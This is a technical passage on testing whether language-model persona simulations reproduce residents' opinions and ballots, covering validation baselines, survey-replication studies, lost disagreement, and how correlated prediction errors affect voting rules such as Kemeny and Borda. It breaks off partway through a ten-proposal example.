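Blind guessing is too weak a baseline, because a language model can already predict much of what people usually like. If anyone could see that two of five proposals belong in fourth and fifth place, and in which order, the odds of guessing the full ranking rise from 1 in 120 to 1 in 6. A fairer baseline is one ranking from the same model with no personas. If that ranking also matches the human result, the match from a thousand personas gives no reason to think the personas added anything, because the question may have had a popular answer that the model could predict without them.

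How strongly a match supports a simulation depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a simulation that represents the residents well would match their ranking 90 percent of the time, and one that only repeats common opinion would match it 60 percent of the time. An analyst who starts out thinking the two are equally likely should be 60 percent confident, after seeing a match, that the simulation represents the residents well. If the alternative were instead blind guessing among six rankings, the same match would raise that confidence to 84 percent. The 90 and 60 percent figures are made up, but the city could estimate the second by running the model without personas on past questions.

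The analyst also needs to know how many attempts came before the match. If 20 persona templates each produced an independent random ranking of three options, the chance that at least one would match the human ranking is 97 percent. Real templates aren't independent, so this figure overstates the problem, but a match is still much weaker evidence if someone chose the template after seeing the human result.

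Some mismatches need not count against a simulation, because two groups of real people can also disagree. Berker and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which two panels reviewed the same papers. In both 2014 and 2021, the panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted papers. To choose among voting rules, Berker and colleagues split the voters at random into two groups, apply each rule to both, and prefer the rule whose two results disagree least. The same procedure gives a human baseline for simulations.

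If we randomly divide the voters in the city split 55 to 45 into two groups of 50, a given group's Kemeny ranking is ABC about 79 percent of the time, and both groups' rankings are ABC only about 58 percent of the time. In the city split 51 to 49, the two groups can never both rank ABC, because that would take at least 52 ABC voters. It would be harsh to fail a simulation for missing a result that half of the real electorate can't reliably reproduce.

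A simulation can also achieve a high match rate because its raters never disagree, which is a fault the test should detect. Any subset of the simulation's 100 identical ballots returns ABC. The simulation therefore matches the full human vote more often than a random half of the humans does, but only because it contains no disagreement.

### Stronger tests

The easiest improvement is to compare the pairwise margins as well as the rankings, since the human ballots used to compute a Kemeny ranking also give the margins. In the opening example, support for A over B is 100 percent among simulated raters and 55 percent among humans. With 100 human voters, the standard error on the human figure is about 5 points, so sampling error can't explain the gap. It could easily explain the difference between 55 and 50 percent, so confirming who is ahead in a close contest takes many more voters than detecting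 a minority missing from the simulated ballots.

Comparing results within subgroups can reveal errors even when the overall margins are correct. Suppose the 55 ABC voters are homeowners and the 45 CBA voters are tenants. A model could get every citywide count right by giving 45 homeowners the ballot CBA and 45 tenants the ballot ABC. Each group's simulated ranking would then be the reverse of its real one. Subgroup comparisons only cover the divisions that the analyst thought to check. If the personas and the analysis both used only age, income and housing, the comparison would miss a Kemeny-relevant division that might really exist between people who live beside the rail yard and everyone else.

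Applying several rules helps if they use different information. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, define a margin matrix rule as one that gives the same result for any profiles with the same pairwise margins. Kemeny, Borda and Copeland are margin matrix rules, as are Baldwin and Nanson, which repeatedly eliminate options with low Borda scores. A simulation that matches the human margins will therefore give the same result as the human votes under all five rules, so testing them adds nothing once the margins have been compared.

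Plurality and the single transferable vote are more useful additions. *Voting Compilation Revisited* works out what information various rules require from a group's ballots if more ballots may follow. Plurality requires the number of first places for each option. The single-winner version of the transferable vote requires, for each option and each set of rivals, the number of voters who rank that option above the whole set. For ten proposals, that table has 5,110 entries, compared with 90 in the table of pairwise counts. A simulation therefore has many more ways to fail a test based on the transferable vote, although matching the winner alone still checks only a small part of the table.

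Removing an option can reveal that a simulation produced the right ranking from the wrong ballots. Of the nine voters in the earlier example, four submitted ABC, three BCA and two CAB. Their Kemeny ranking is ABC, and nine simulated copies of ABC match it. If the city withdraws B, the people prefer C to A by 5 to 4, while the copies still prefer A by 9 to 0. For this test, the analyst can delete B from the human ballots, as long as its absence wouldn't change how people compare A and C. The model should get a new prompt that leaves B out, because in actual use it would see only the shorter list.

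Adding options works similarly. Electowiki's *Kemeny–Young method* notes that near-copies of one option can change which other option wins under Kemeny's rule, and that the effect grows with the number of copies. Suppose C is the market, and the city adds three slightly different markets that each of the nine voters ranks directly below C. Putting A first now produces at least 31 disagreements, whereas putting B first, then the four markets, then A produces 30. B replaces A as the winner, although no voter has changed their ranking of the original three. The nine copies of ABC would still elect A. This test takes more work than deletion because people have to rank the longer list.

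All of these tests are more informative when run on many questions. If a simulation matches the human result on 30 questions out of 30, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is still about 10 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take about 300 questions without a failure. The questions also have to be reasonably independent. Thirty votes on where to put playgrounds may test only whether the model reproduces parents' preference for playgrounds.

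The analyst should fix the questions, prompts and rules before seeing any human results, and should include questions on which people are closely divided. On those questions, a small error in the margin can reverse the result, and the personas can add the most to the model's answers without them. For the rail yard, the best test set would be past local land-use decisions that are unlikely to be in the model's training text. A city may have only a dozen of these. Even if all twelve matched, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 22 percent.

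## How closely simulated populations reproduce human opinions

A simulated ranking that matches the human one is only weak evidence that the ballots behind it match too, so the ballots need to be tested separately. Researchers can do this with surveys, by asking the same questions of people and of a model imitating those people, then comparing the answers. Lisa Argyle and colleagues popularized this approach in 2023. They gave GPT-3 short profiles of real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running US political survey, and had it answer as each of them. They reported that these "silicon samples" could reproduce the overall pattern of answers in demographic groups.

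That leaves open how close the resemblance has to be. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, distinguish three levels, each stricter than the one before:

- Averages: the simulated answers to each question have the same mean as the human ones.
- Spread: they also vary as much as the human answers do, with the same shape of distribution.
- Individuals: each simulated person also departs from the average in the same way as the real person.

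Shuffling a perfect set of simulated ballots among residents would preserve the averages and the spread, but the ballots would no longer match individual residents. An anonymous voting rule would still return the right result, because it ignores who cast each ballot. Shuffling the scores for each proposal separately would be more harmful, because it would mix scores from different ballots and could change the pairwise majorities.

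Most research tests only the lowest level of agreement, whether simulated and human answers match on average. Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 compared only averages, 11 compared the spread of answers, and 6 compared each person's predicted and actual answers across several questions.

### Averages

Models predict averages best. Ahn and colleagues reanalysed four public datasets. In one, a collection of studies known as the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 had predicted how 1,728 people would answer 133 questions, using each person's earlier survey answers. Across the questions, the average human and simulated answers had a correlation of 0.774 and differed by about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A model this accurate could usually distinguish a popular proposal from an unpopular one, but it could easily reverse the order of two proposals with similar support.

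*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the World Values Survey. The model received the demographic profiles of 2,012 participants in Singapore and simulated each person 30 times. Over 27 questions about immigration and ethics, the average simulated answer was about 0.4 human standard deviations from the real one. Some errors were much larger. When asked whether immigration gives asylum to persecuted people, the human participants averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree). The simulated average was 1.76 when the model received the questions in separate prompts and 1.30 when it received them all at once.

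A Korean test is closer to the city's problem because each question is a choice between two policies. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* compared 640 personas, run on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, with two national surveys. This table gives the percentage preferring the first policy in each pair.

| Policy choice | People | Personas | Model without a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment over economic growth | 68 | 90 | 100 |
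| Tougher environmental penalties over voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 18 |
| Adapting to climate change over changing energy sources | 70 | 97 | 1 |
| Renewable energy technology over recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 100 |
| Flexible work over higher parental-leave benefits | 61 | 100 | 100 |
| More childcare over a better curriculum | 58 | 79 | 100 |
| Tax benefits over cash support for families | 56 | 11 | 0 |
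| Easier housing loans over reserved housing for young families | 53 | 98 | 49 |

The personas picked the majority's policy on five of the eight questions. The model without a persona picked it on four, the number expected from coin tosses. All three of the personas' mistakes were on questions where the human majority was 56 percent or smaller, but their predictions were not close to the actual results. For example, they put support for tax benefits at 11 percent when it was 56 percent.

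### Lost disagreement

The Korean personas also tended to agree with each other far more than the public did, and other studies find the same. In the Megastudy, the standard deviation of simulated answers to a typical question was only 0.63 times that of human answers. The ratio was 0.58 in Twin-2K-500, a panel of about 2,000 people who answered more than 500 questions, and 0.49 in SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. The distributions also differed in shape, since the human answers in the Megastudy still had a noticeably different skew from the model's after Ahn and colleagues compressed them to the model's narrower range.

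ANES is the exception, with a ratio of 0.99. This is a success for silicon samples, but it comes from four questions and GPT-3, which is now a very old model.

GPT-5.4's answers for Singapore varied less than people's on every question. On average, their standard deviation was 23.9 percent of the human one with separate prompts and 22.9 percent with a single prompt. A standard deviation 23.9 percent as large means only about 6 percent of the variance. On eight questions, the simulated answers didn't vary at all. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), every simulated person gave benefits fraud a 1, while real people averaged 2.51 with a standard deviation of 2.20. The model did much better on homosexuality, where its answers had 66 to 70 percent of the human standard deviation. Lam and colleagues suggest that it identified homosexuality as the one moral question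 on which Singaporeans are openly divided.

A persona represents a group of people who share a description, so it matters especially if simulation loses the disagreement within such groups. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, divided ANES participants into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion. They measured disagreement with the variation ratio, the share of a group that does not choose its most common answer. On abortion, this ratio was below 5 percent in 40 percent of the human groups and 80 percent of GPT-4's simulated groups. On policy towards unauthorised immigrants, the same was true of 30 percent of the human groups and nearly all of the simulated ones.

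The true difference is probably larger, because small groups make people look more united than they are. The survey had about 6,500 participants, an average of 16 per group, and a group with only one participant is unanimous by definition.

The Korean study has the most direct evidence about ballots. In a second test, GPT-6-sol received the surveys' original questions, which list five to nine options and ask for a first and second choice. Two people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 3.7 to 7.6 percent of the time. Two personas with the same four characteristics did so 46 to 47 percent of the time, even though each also had its own written life story. The people agreed as often as a group spread evenly across 13 to 27 pairs of options would, and the personas as often as a group spread evenly across about two.

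Li and colleagues offer an explanation for this uniformity. Suppose 60 percent of a group prefers the playground and 40 percent the market. A model that answers "playground" 60 percent of the time matches a randomly chosen member with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. One that always answers "playground" matches with probability 0.60. In general, if a share pᵢ of the group holds opinion i and the model gives that answer with probability qᵢ, the chance of a match is

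p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

The expected rate at which a model matches individuals' answers cannot exceed the largest pᵢ, the share of people who give the most common answer. The model reaches that maximum by always giving that answer, so selecting models by how often they match individuals tends to favor those that leave out minority opinions.

Li and colleagues think language models learn this habit because their training rewards accuracy. That is only partly convincing, because the first stage of training usually rewards correct probabilities and penalises overconfidence in the most common answer. Later training, which teaches models to follow instructions as assistants, seems a likelier cause. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Hu and colleagues in which models without this later training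 did better on questions that divide people, while models with it did better where people mostly agree. This could also explain the ANES exception, because OpenAI released GPT-3 before it began training its models as assistants.

Simulated people also combine opinions differently from real people. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related among real people and among simulated people. The two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.69 for ethics, but only 0.28 to 0.42 for immigration. Because a ballot combines several judgements by one person, a simulation could correctly predict support for each rail yard proposal and still produce combinations of opinions that few residents hold.

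### Individual answers

To test individual fidelity, Ahn and colleagues divide each answer into four parts:

answer = average for the question + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The person signal is how far someone tends to answer above or below average across all questions. The person-by-item signal is that person's particular reaction to a given question. Noise is whatever changes when the person answers the same question again.

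Suppose residents give the playground an average of 70 points, the market 60 and a garden 50, and one resident gives them 65, 85 and 45. Her scores are 5 points above average overall, which is her person signal. If there is no noise, her person-by-item signals are −10 for the playground, +20 for the market and −10 for the garden. Adding 5 points to every score doesn't change the order of the proposals, so she ranks the market first only because of her person-by-item signal. A model that missed this signal would predict the same ranking for her as for everyone else.

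Ahn and colleagues estimated the size of these parts from Twin-2K-500, whose participants answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. After subtracting the average for each question, they found that 38.8 percent of the remaining variance was noise. The other 61.2 percent was stable, and is the most any model could predict. It consisted of 6.4 percentage points of person signal and 54.8 of person-by-item signal.

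They then subtracted the human average for each question from both the human and the simulated answers and calculated the squared correlation between what was left. The last column of the table gives the results, next to the average accuracy of the model and of a much simpler predictor, which predicts that each person will give the average of other people's answers. Accuracy definitions differ between datasets, so the two accuracy figures are comparable only within a row.

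| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average | Individual deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |

The models picked up something about individuals, since the explained share fell from 4.4 percent to almost zero when Ahn and colleagues randomly exchanged predictions between participants in the Megastudy. But the 5.3 percent explained in Twin-2K-500 was only about 9 percent of what was predictable. The model recovered about 10 percent of the person-by-item signal, which determines a ranking, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent.

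The simple average was more accurate than the model in all four datasets. The comparison is partly unfair because calculating the average requires human answers, which the model didn't have and a city that hasn't surveyed anyone wouldn't have either. A city also wouldn't want to use the average for a vote, because it would give every resident the same ballot. The comparison mainly shows that a method can score high on accuracy without capturing any differences between people's opinions.

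Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that models given two-hour interviews with participants reproduced their survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own two weeks later. In Twin-2K-500, the model reached 89 percent on a similar measure, but predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6 percent. Park's result may still reflect real knowledge of the participants, but the 85 percent figure alone can't establish that.

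The model did better on questions relevant to civic votes. On the ten Twin-2K-500 questions that asked whether participants supported particular policies, it recovered roughly a quarter of the person-by-item signal, which is what makes a person's views distinctive. On the other questions, it recovered less than 1 percent. Policy opinions may be easier to predict because the personas contained more relevant information about them, although Ahn and colleagues couldn't determine whether the personas or the model caused the difference.

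### More detail and more training

In the Megastudy, telling the model more about each person raised the explained share from 0.1 percent with an empty persona to 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with the full survey record. Four alternative models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better, scoring between 2.2 and 3.4 percent.

The records contained more information than the models used. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the same records. It explained 9 percent of individual deviations in the Megastudy and 15.4 percent in Twin-2K-500, but the regression was trained on other participants' answers to each question. If the city had a human sample, it might therefore predict the remaining residents' answers better with a regression than with personas.

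Fine-tuning on human answers had mixed effects. In the Megastudy, it raised the typical spread of answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human level. But the recovered person-by-item signal fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percent of the variance, and the average error on question means rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points. The fine-tuned model produced more disagreement, but largely among the wrong people and on the wrong questions. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning reduced the recovered signal from 5.7 to 0.5 percent.

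Fine-tuned models did better on material close to their training data. Developers trained two models on 170 of the SocSci210 studies and held out the other 40. One model explained 7.6 percent of individual deviations on the training studies and 0.7 percent on the held-out studies. The second explained 3.7 percent and 1.8 percent, and a model without fine-tuning also explained 1.8 percent on the held-out studies. This helps explain why fine-tuned models improved estimates of what a group wanted in the Brazilian experiment, where they had learned from choices among the same proposals that they later made predictions about. A city that fine-tuned a model on old planning votes would be using it for the harder task of predicting votes on new proposals.

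### Subgroups and countries

Groups that differ from the majority have the most to lose if a simulation gets group differences wrong. The Korean researchers made 110 comparisons between demographic groups that differed in the human surveys. The personas matched the direction of the difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. They did no better when the human groups were more than 5 points apart, matching the direction in 14 of 39 comparisons and reversing it in 19. For example, people aged 60 and over were more supportive of tougher environmental penalties than those under 30, but the oldest personas were the least supportive of any age group.

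Across six models from several developers, the average error for a group was between 23 and 31 points, and no model predicted the right direction in more than 51 of the 110 comparisons, so GPT-6-sol was not unusually inaccurate.

Adding political information to personas seems to help. The same researchers built 498 personas from the records of people surveyed before a 2017 Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. These personas included the person's party as well as age, sex, province and occupation. When human groups differed by more than 5 points, the models usually identified the more supportive group. Their estimates of each group's support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

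Most of the early evidence for silicon samples comes from the United States, and models may simulate people in other countries less accurately. According to Lam and colleagues, an earlier study of Singapore by Tan and colleagues found that simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Such a simulation would represent some residents better than others even if its personas matched the census perfectly.

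Thin training data from outside the West is probably not the only cause of these failures. The Korean researchers found a similar mismatch when they compared 256 American personas with Pew Research Center surveys, and the Megastudy's model gave a narrow range of answers even though it had detailed records of each participant. There is good evidence that models fail in Korea and Singapore, but less evidence that they do much worse there than in the United States. The studies used different questions and measures, so comparing their error rates directly would be misleading.

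### Sensitivity to the prompt

In a human survey, the answers of subgroups, such as men and women, add up to the answers of the whole sample, however finely the analyst divides it. Li and colleagues found that this isn't true of simulated answers. When they gave GPT-4 up to three characteristics (sex, race and education), its most common answer on abortion was that the law should always permit it as a personal choice. When they added religion and combined the groups in their real proportions, the most common answer for the same population was that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. The largest Llama 3.1 model changed its answer in the same way.

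Changing an irrelevant detail can also have a large effect on simulated opinions. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, tested this on Turkish data from the World Values Survey. Changing a detail relevant to the question moved the predicted average by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, while changing an irrelevant one moved it by 1.49. The first shift is therefore not, on its own, good evidence that the model understood how the detail affects opinions. A city testing whether simulated residents react to less parking at the market should also test an irrelevant change, such as a different name for the car park.

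Asking the questions together in a single prompt or separately made less difference overall. In Singapore, the two methods had similar average errors, and the single prompt cost half as much. Answers to individual questions could still differ a lot between the methods. On whether immigration increases crime, scored from 0 (agree) to 2 (disagree), people averaged 1.04, while the simulated average was 1.51 with separate prompts and 1.08 with a single one.

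The response format doesn't explain the Korean results either. The average gap was 29 points when personas chose between two policies, 31 when they answered the original questionnaire, and 33 when its options came in random order. The questionnaire's longer list of options also revealed an error that a test offering only the two policies in the earlier table would have missed. On housing, 98.8 percent of personas put building dedicated homes for young families among their top two choices, compared with 33.7 percent of people.

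### Asking for the whole distribution

The city could ask the model what percentage of residents would give each answer, instead of asking a thousand personas for one answer each. Özkan tested this method, called verbalized sampling, with three models. He scored them by the percentage of simulated answers that could stay the same when matching the human distribution exactly. If 10 percent would have to change, the score is 90. Verbalized sampling raised the scores by about 7 to 10 points.

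Using distributions instead of individual answers also overcorrected the loss of disagreement. The simulated standard deviation rose from 0.40–0.56 times the human one to 1.26–1.37 times. A mathematical adjustment that preserved the mean reduced this ratio to 1.11 and added another 2.1 points to the score.

A predicted distribution describes a group and contains no individual ballots. The city could still calculate a Kemeny ranking from predicted percentages for all 45 pairs of proposals, but those percentages might not match any possible set of complete rankings. Özkan suggests assigning the predicted answers to personas according to their profiles. That would restore the right number of people with each answer, but errors about which people hold which opinions would remain.

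Simpler methods don't seem to restore the missing variation. Özkan varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0.3 to 1.3, and the spread of simulated answers stayed at about half the human spread. A higher temperature makes one persona's answers less predictable, but the missing variation is mostly between personas.

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) found something similar for open-ended questions. Across 100 questions and seven models, raising the temperature or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had very little effect on the range of opinions. A single sentence giving the persona's occupation had 2.5 times the effect of the best of these methods, and on most models it gave more than half the gain of a full biography. Adding name, age, race, gender and location sometimes reduced the range. Yao did not compare the range with that of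 human opinions, so a model could score well by producing disagreements that nobody has.

### Choosing what goes into a persona

Relevant information about a person helps more than a longer description. Fröhling and colleagues describe a study by Hwang and colleagues in which the person's three past opinions most similar to the new question were as useful as demographics, ideology and 16 random opinions combined. Fröhling and colleagues also report that in another study, irrelevant details such as names and favourite colours lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points, although its tasks had correct answers, unlike opinion surveys.

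Özkan also found that personas built from five of a person's values predicted ten other attitudes better than demographics alone, by 2.9 points for one model and 3.6 for another. Invented backstories, which can make a simulated resident more believable to a reader, lowered the scores by 10 to 11 points and reduced the spread of answers to between 0.20 and 0.37 of the human level.

Fröhling and colleagues expect personas to be most useful on questions that divide people. When nearly everyone agrees, the model's default answer is probably right, and adding personal details can only make it less accurate. This hypothesis is plausible, and it would be good news for voting, since cities most need information on divided questions. But the Korean personas' errors on close questions suggest that a simulation with personas may be better than one without them and still be far from accurate.

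In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had a model write personas from film reviews, shopping histories and answers to other surveys. They measured error as the share of simulated answers that would have to move to match the human distribution. On the US General Social Survey, giving the model one characteristic, such as age or sex, produced an error of 0.151. Personas based on shopping had an error of 0.163, and those based on film reviews had an error of 0.169, the same as giving no description. Across five target surveys, personas from outside sources beat the single characteristic in only two, by at most 0.014.

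Part of the problem was that the model had to guess each person's demographics from their films or purchases, and it often guessed wrong. Lee and colleagues report substantial improvement with the correct labels. Personas built from earlier answers to the target survey worked best, particularly for small groups, and their predictions improved as the researchers included more questions. This is encouraging for a committee that already has records of its members' views, but the city's most reliable way to improve the simulation is to ask residents more questions.

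### Published results in the training data

A model could also score well by reproducing published survey results from its training data. Its test scores would then overstate its accuracy on new questions, such as the one about the rail yard. Özkan cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which controlled for this leakage.

His own test on a past Turkish election shows how it can happen. When he asked for the distribution of votes, the model misallocated only about 5 percent of them, but the result was almost certainly in its training data. When he simulated individual voters from their values, the largest party received 88 percent of the votes instead of its actual 42.6 percent. A developer who reported only the first result would appear to have simulated the electorate very well.

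Knowing a result doesn't always improve a simulation. All six models in the Korean study could correctly state that the Shin-Kori panel had recommended finishing the reactors. But in the survey taken before the panel's deliberations, 57 percent of people who chose a side supported finishing them, while support among the simulated personas ranged from 29 to 89 percent depending on the model. Three of the six models produced a majority for stopping construction. When the researchers replaced the plant's name with a fictional one, no model moved more than 2 points closer to the panel's real results, and three moved further away.

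Leakage of survey results into training data may explain a model's good scores, but not poor ones. Even if GPT-5.4 had seen the published Singapore results, it reproduced less than a quarter of the human standard deviation. Researchers can rule out recall by recording a model's predictions before the human survey takes place.

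## Which prediction errors cancel when ballots are combined

Whether the errors in simulated ballots cancel depends on which voters the model gets wrong and on whether the errors have a common cause.

### Equal and unequal error rates

Suppose a share p of residents prefers the playground to the market. The model wrongly gives the market the votes of a share a of the playground's supporters, and wrongly gives the playground the votes of a share b of the market's supporters. The playground's expected share of the simulated vote is

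q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If both error rates equal e, this becomes

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

The playground's lead shrinks because its supporters are the larger camp and have more votes to lose, so they lose more than they gain. The playground still stays ahead as long as e is below one half.

With different error rates, the result can reverse. In both columns below, 55 percent of residents prefer the playground.

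| | Errors on both sides | Errors on one side |
|---|---|---|
| Playground supporters miscast | 20% | 20% |
| Market supporters miscast | 20% | 0% |
| Ballots predicted correctly | 80% | 89% |
| Simulated support for the playground | 53% | 44% |
| Simulated winner | Playground | Market |

The more accurate model picks the wrong winner. A model that made no errors about the market's supporters would still reverse the result if it were wrong about just over 9 percent of the playground's supporters, even though it would be right about nearly 95 percent of residents.

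Simulating more residents brings the result closer to its expected value, even if that value is wrong, so it doesn't correct for errors on one side. If the errors are independent, the playground wins about 73 percent of the time with 100 residents and 99 percent with 1,000 when the model makes errors on both sides. When the errors are on one side, the playground wins about 1 percent of the time with 100 residents and practically never with 1,000.

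If a simulation mispredicts voters on both sides of a question at the same rate, the errors can only move the result towards 50 percent. In the Korean comparison of personas with surveys, all eight simulated results were further from 50 percent than the human ones, so the error rate must have been higher on one side of each question.

This can happen when the model gives everyone in a group the group's most common answer. Suppose 60 percent of residents are tenants, who prefer the playground by 55 to 45, and 40 percent are homeowners, who prefer the market by 90 to 10. Only 37 percent of all residents prefer the playground, but a model that assigns every tenant a playground vote and every homeowner a market vote puts the figure at 60 percent. It predicts the majority in both groups correctly, but it predicts the wrong vote for 43 percent of the market's supporters and only 11 percent of the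 playground's. The result is like an election in which the winner of each district takes all its votes.

Adding demographic details to the prompt may not even out the errors. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two models on more than 70,000 answers from the US part of the World Values Survey. Personas brought no clear overall improvement. Results for most questions barely changed, but those for a few questions and some underrepresented groups were disproportionately distorted. An average over all questions would understate these errors, which are the least likely to cancel because they are concentrated. A city needs real ballots to compare with the predicted ones in order to estimate a and b separately, which is another reason to collect a human reference sample.

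### Errors that simulated voters share

Errors also fail to cancel when many simulated voters make the same ones. If n raters have errors with an average correlation of r, their effective sample size is

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

When raters' errors are positively correlated, their average is only as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent raters. If the correlation r between any two raters' errors is 0.1, averaging a thousand raters is about as precise as averaging ten independent ones, and adding more raters can never raise that number above 1/r, which is ten.

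Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors can make a simulated vote much less reliable. Suppose the model that miscasts 20 percent of voters on each side does so only on average over many questions. On any one question it leans towards one of the options, and the size and direction of the lean vary. A correlation of 0.1 then corresponds to a typical lean of about 13 points. The model might miscast 33 percent of the playground's supporters and 7 percent of the market's on one question, and do the reverse on the next. If the leans follow a bell curve, 1,000 simulated residents pick the right winner in a 55 to 45 contest about 59 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if the errors are independent.

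On any single question, correlated errors look like one-sided errors, except that their direction isn't known in advance. The Korean personas missed the human figures by an average of 29 points, so 13 points may be too low an estimate of the typical lean.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlated among nine language models from seven model families. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached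 about 94 percent.

Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent models would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Kohli also tried weighting the more accurate models more heavily and using a standard statistical method to estimate each rater's reliability. Across four datasets, these methods recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlation, even with access to the correct answers, because the votes didn't contain the information needed to recover the rest.

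Kohli tested different models, not personas run on one model. Such personas share all of that model's training, so their errors are probably at least as correlated as those of different models, although detailed personas could in principle reduce the correlation somewhat.

Spreading the personas across several models may do little to make their errors cancel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This happened more often between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Better models could therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

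*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of this correlation is an artefact of measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two models that forecast 50 percent on every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though their forecasts never favoured either outcome.

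Some shared errors don't affect a ranking. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), the model EXAONE showed a bias consistent with a tendency to agree, while Gemini tended to give low answers. A tendency to agree would raise the scores of all ten rail yard proposals without changing their order, unless some proposals were worded in a way that drew more agreement than others.

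Errors can also be linked within a single ballot. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes work by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were too strongly correlated. If a model overestimates how consistent a resident's views are, one error about her outlook can put several pairs of proposals in the wrong order.

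### Virtual democracy

Some of the best theory on this problem comes from work on virtual democracy, which uses models much simpler than LLMs. Researchers ask people to make some choices, train a model of each person's preferences on those choices, and use the models to predict everyone's ballots on a new question. A voting rule then combines the predicted ballots.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to data from the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a self-driving car should spare if its brakes fail. The data contain 18.3 million pairwise choices from 1.3 million people, or about 14 per person. A car can't run a separate model of each person in an emergency, so the researchers merged the models into one model of society's preferences. They prove that, for the kind of merged model they used, the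 same option wins under plurality, Borda, Copeland and many other rules.

This makes the choice of voting rule irrelevant, but the merged model describes rankings scattered around one central order, even if the real voters form two opposed camps. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses the same data with less merging. It trains one model per country and uses the models as voters. That preserves disagreement between countries but can still hide minorities within them, as in the example of tenants and homeowners.

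In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) used a separate model for each voter. They were working with a non-profit that decides which organisation, such as a food pantry or housing authority, should receive each food donation. The voters were donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Each made roughly 100 choices between two possible recipients, described by features such as distance and the time since the last donation. The models then ranked hundreds of recipients on each voter's behalf and predicted about 90 percent of pairwise choices correctly. The researchers wanted a voting rule that, despite the prediction errors, would usually return the same ranking as the voters' true preferences.

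### Borda, Kemeny and misplaced options

Kahng and colleagues assume that each voter has her own true ranking and that the model predicts a noisy version of it. The probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to φᴰ, where D is its Kendall distance from the true one and φ is a number between 0 and 1. A higher φ means more noise. Two options next to each other in her true ranking swap with probability φ/(1 + φ), which is 20 percent when φ is 0.25. Options far apart rarely swap. With ten options and the same φ, her first and last choices swap about once in 40,000 predictions.

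Under this noise, they prove that Borda is robust. If the true average Borda scores of two options differ by enough, the probability that prediction errors reverse their order is at most εⁿ, where n is the number of voters. ε can be as small as one likes, but a smaller ε requires a larger gap between the scores. The gap must be at least 2Tκ log κ, where T is a constant that depends on ε and on the model's accuracy, measured as the probability that it ranks a voter's first choice above her κ-th choice. This holds because errors usually move an option only a few places on a ballot, which changes its Borda score by only a few points, and large changes on many ballots at once are very unlikely.

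Kemeny's rule has no such guarantee. Nor does any other rule that simply follows the pairwise majorities when they form no cycle, a family that includes Copeland's and Schulze's. The proof constructs an electorate with large majorities that prediction errors nevertheless reverse. A version with the city's ten proposals has two camps:

- 55 percent rank the playground first, the market second and the other eight proposals below them.
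- 45 percent rank the market first, then the other eight in the same order, and the playground last.

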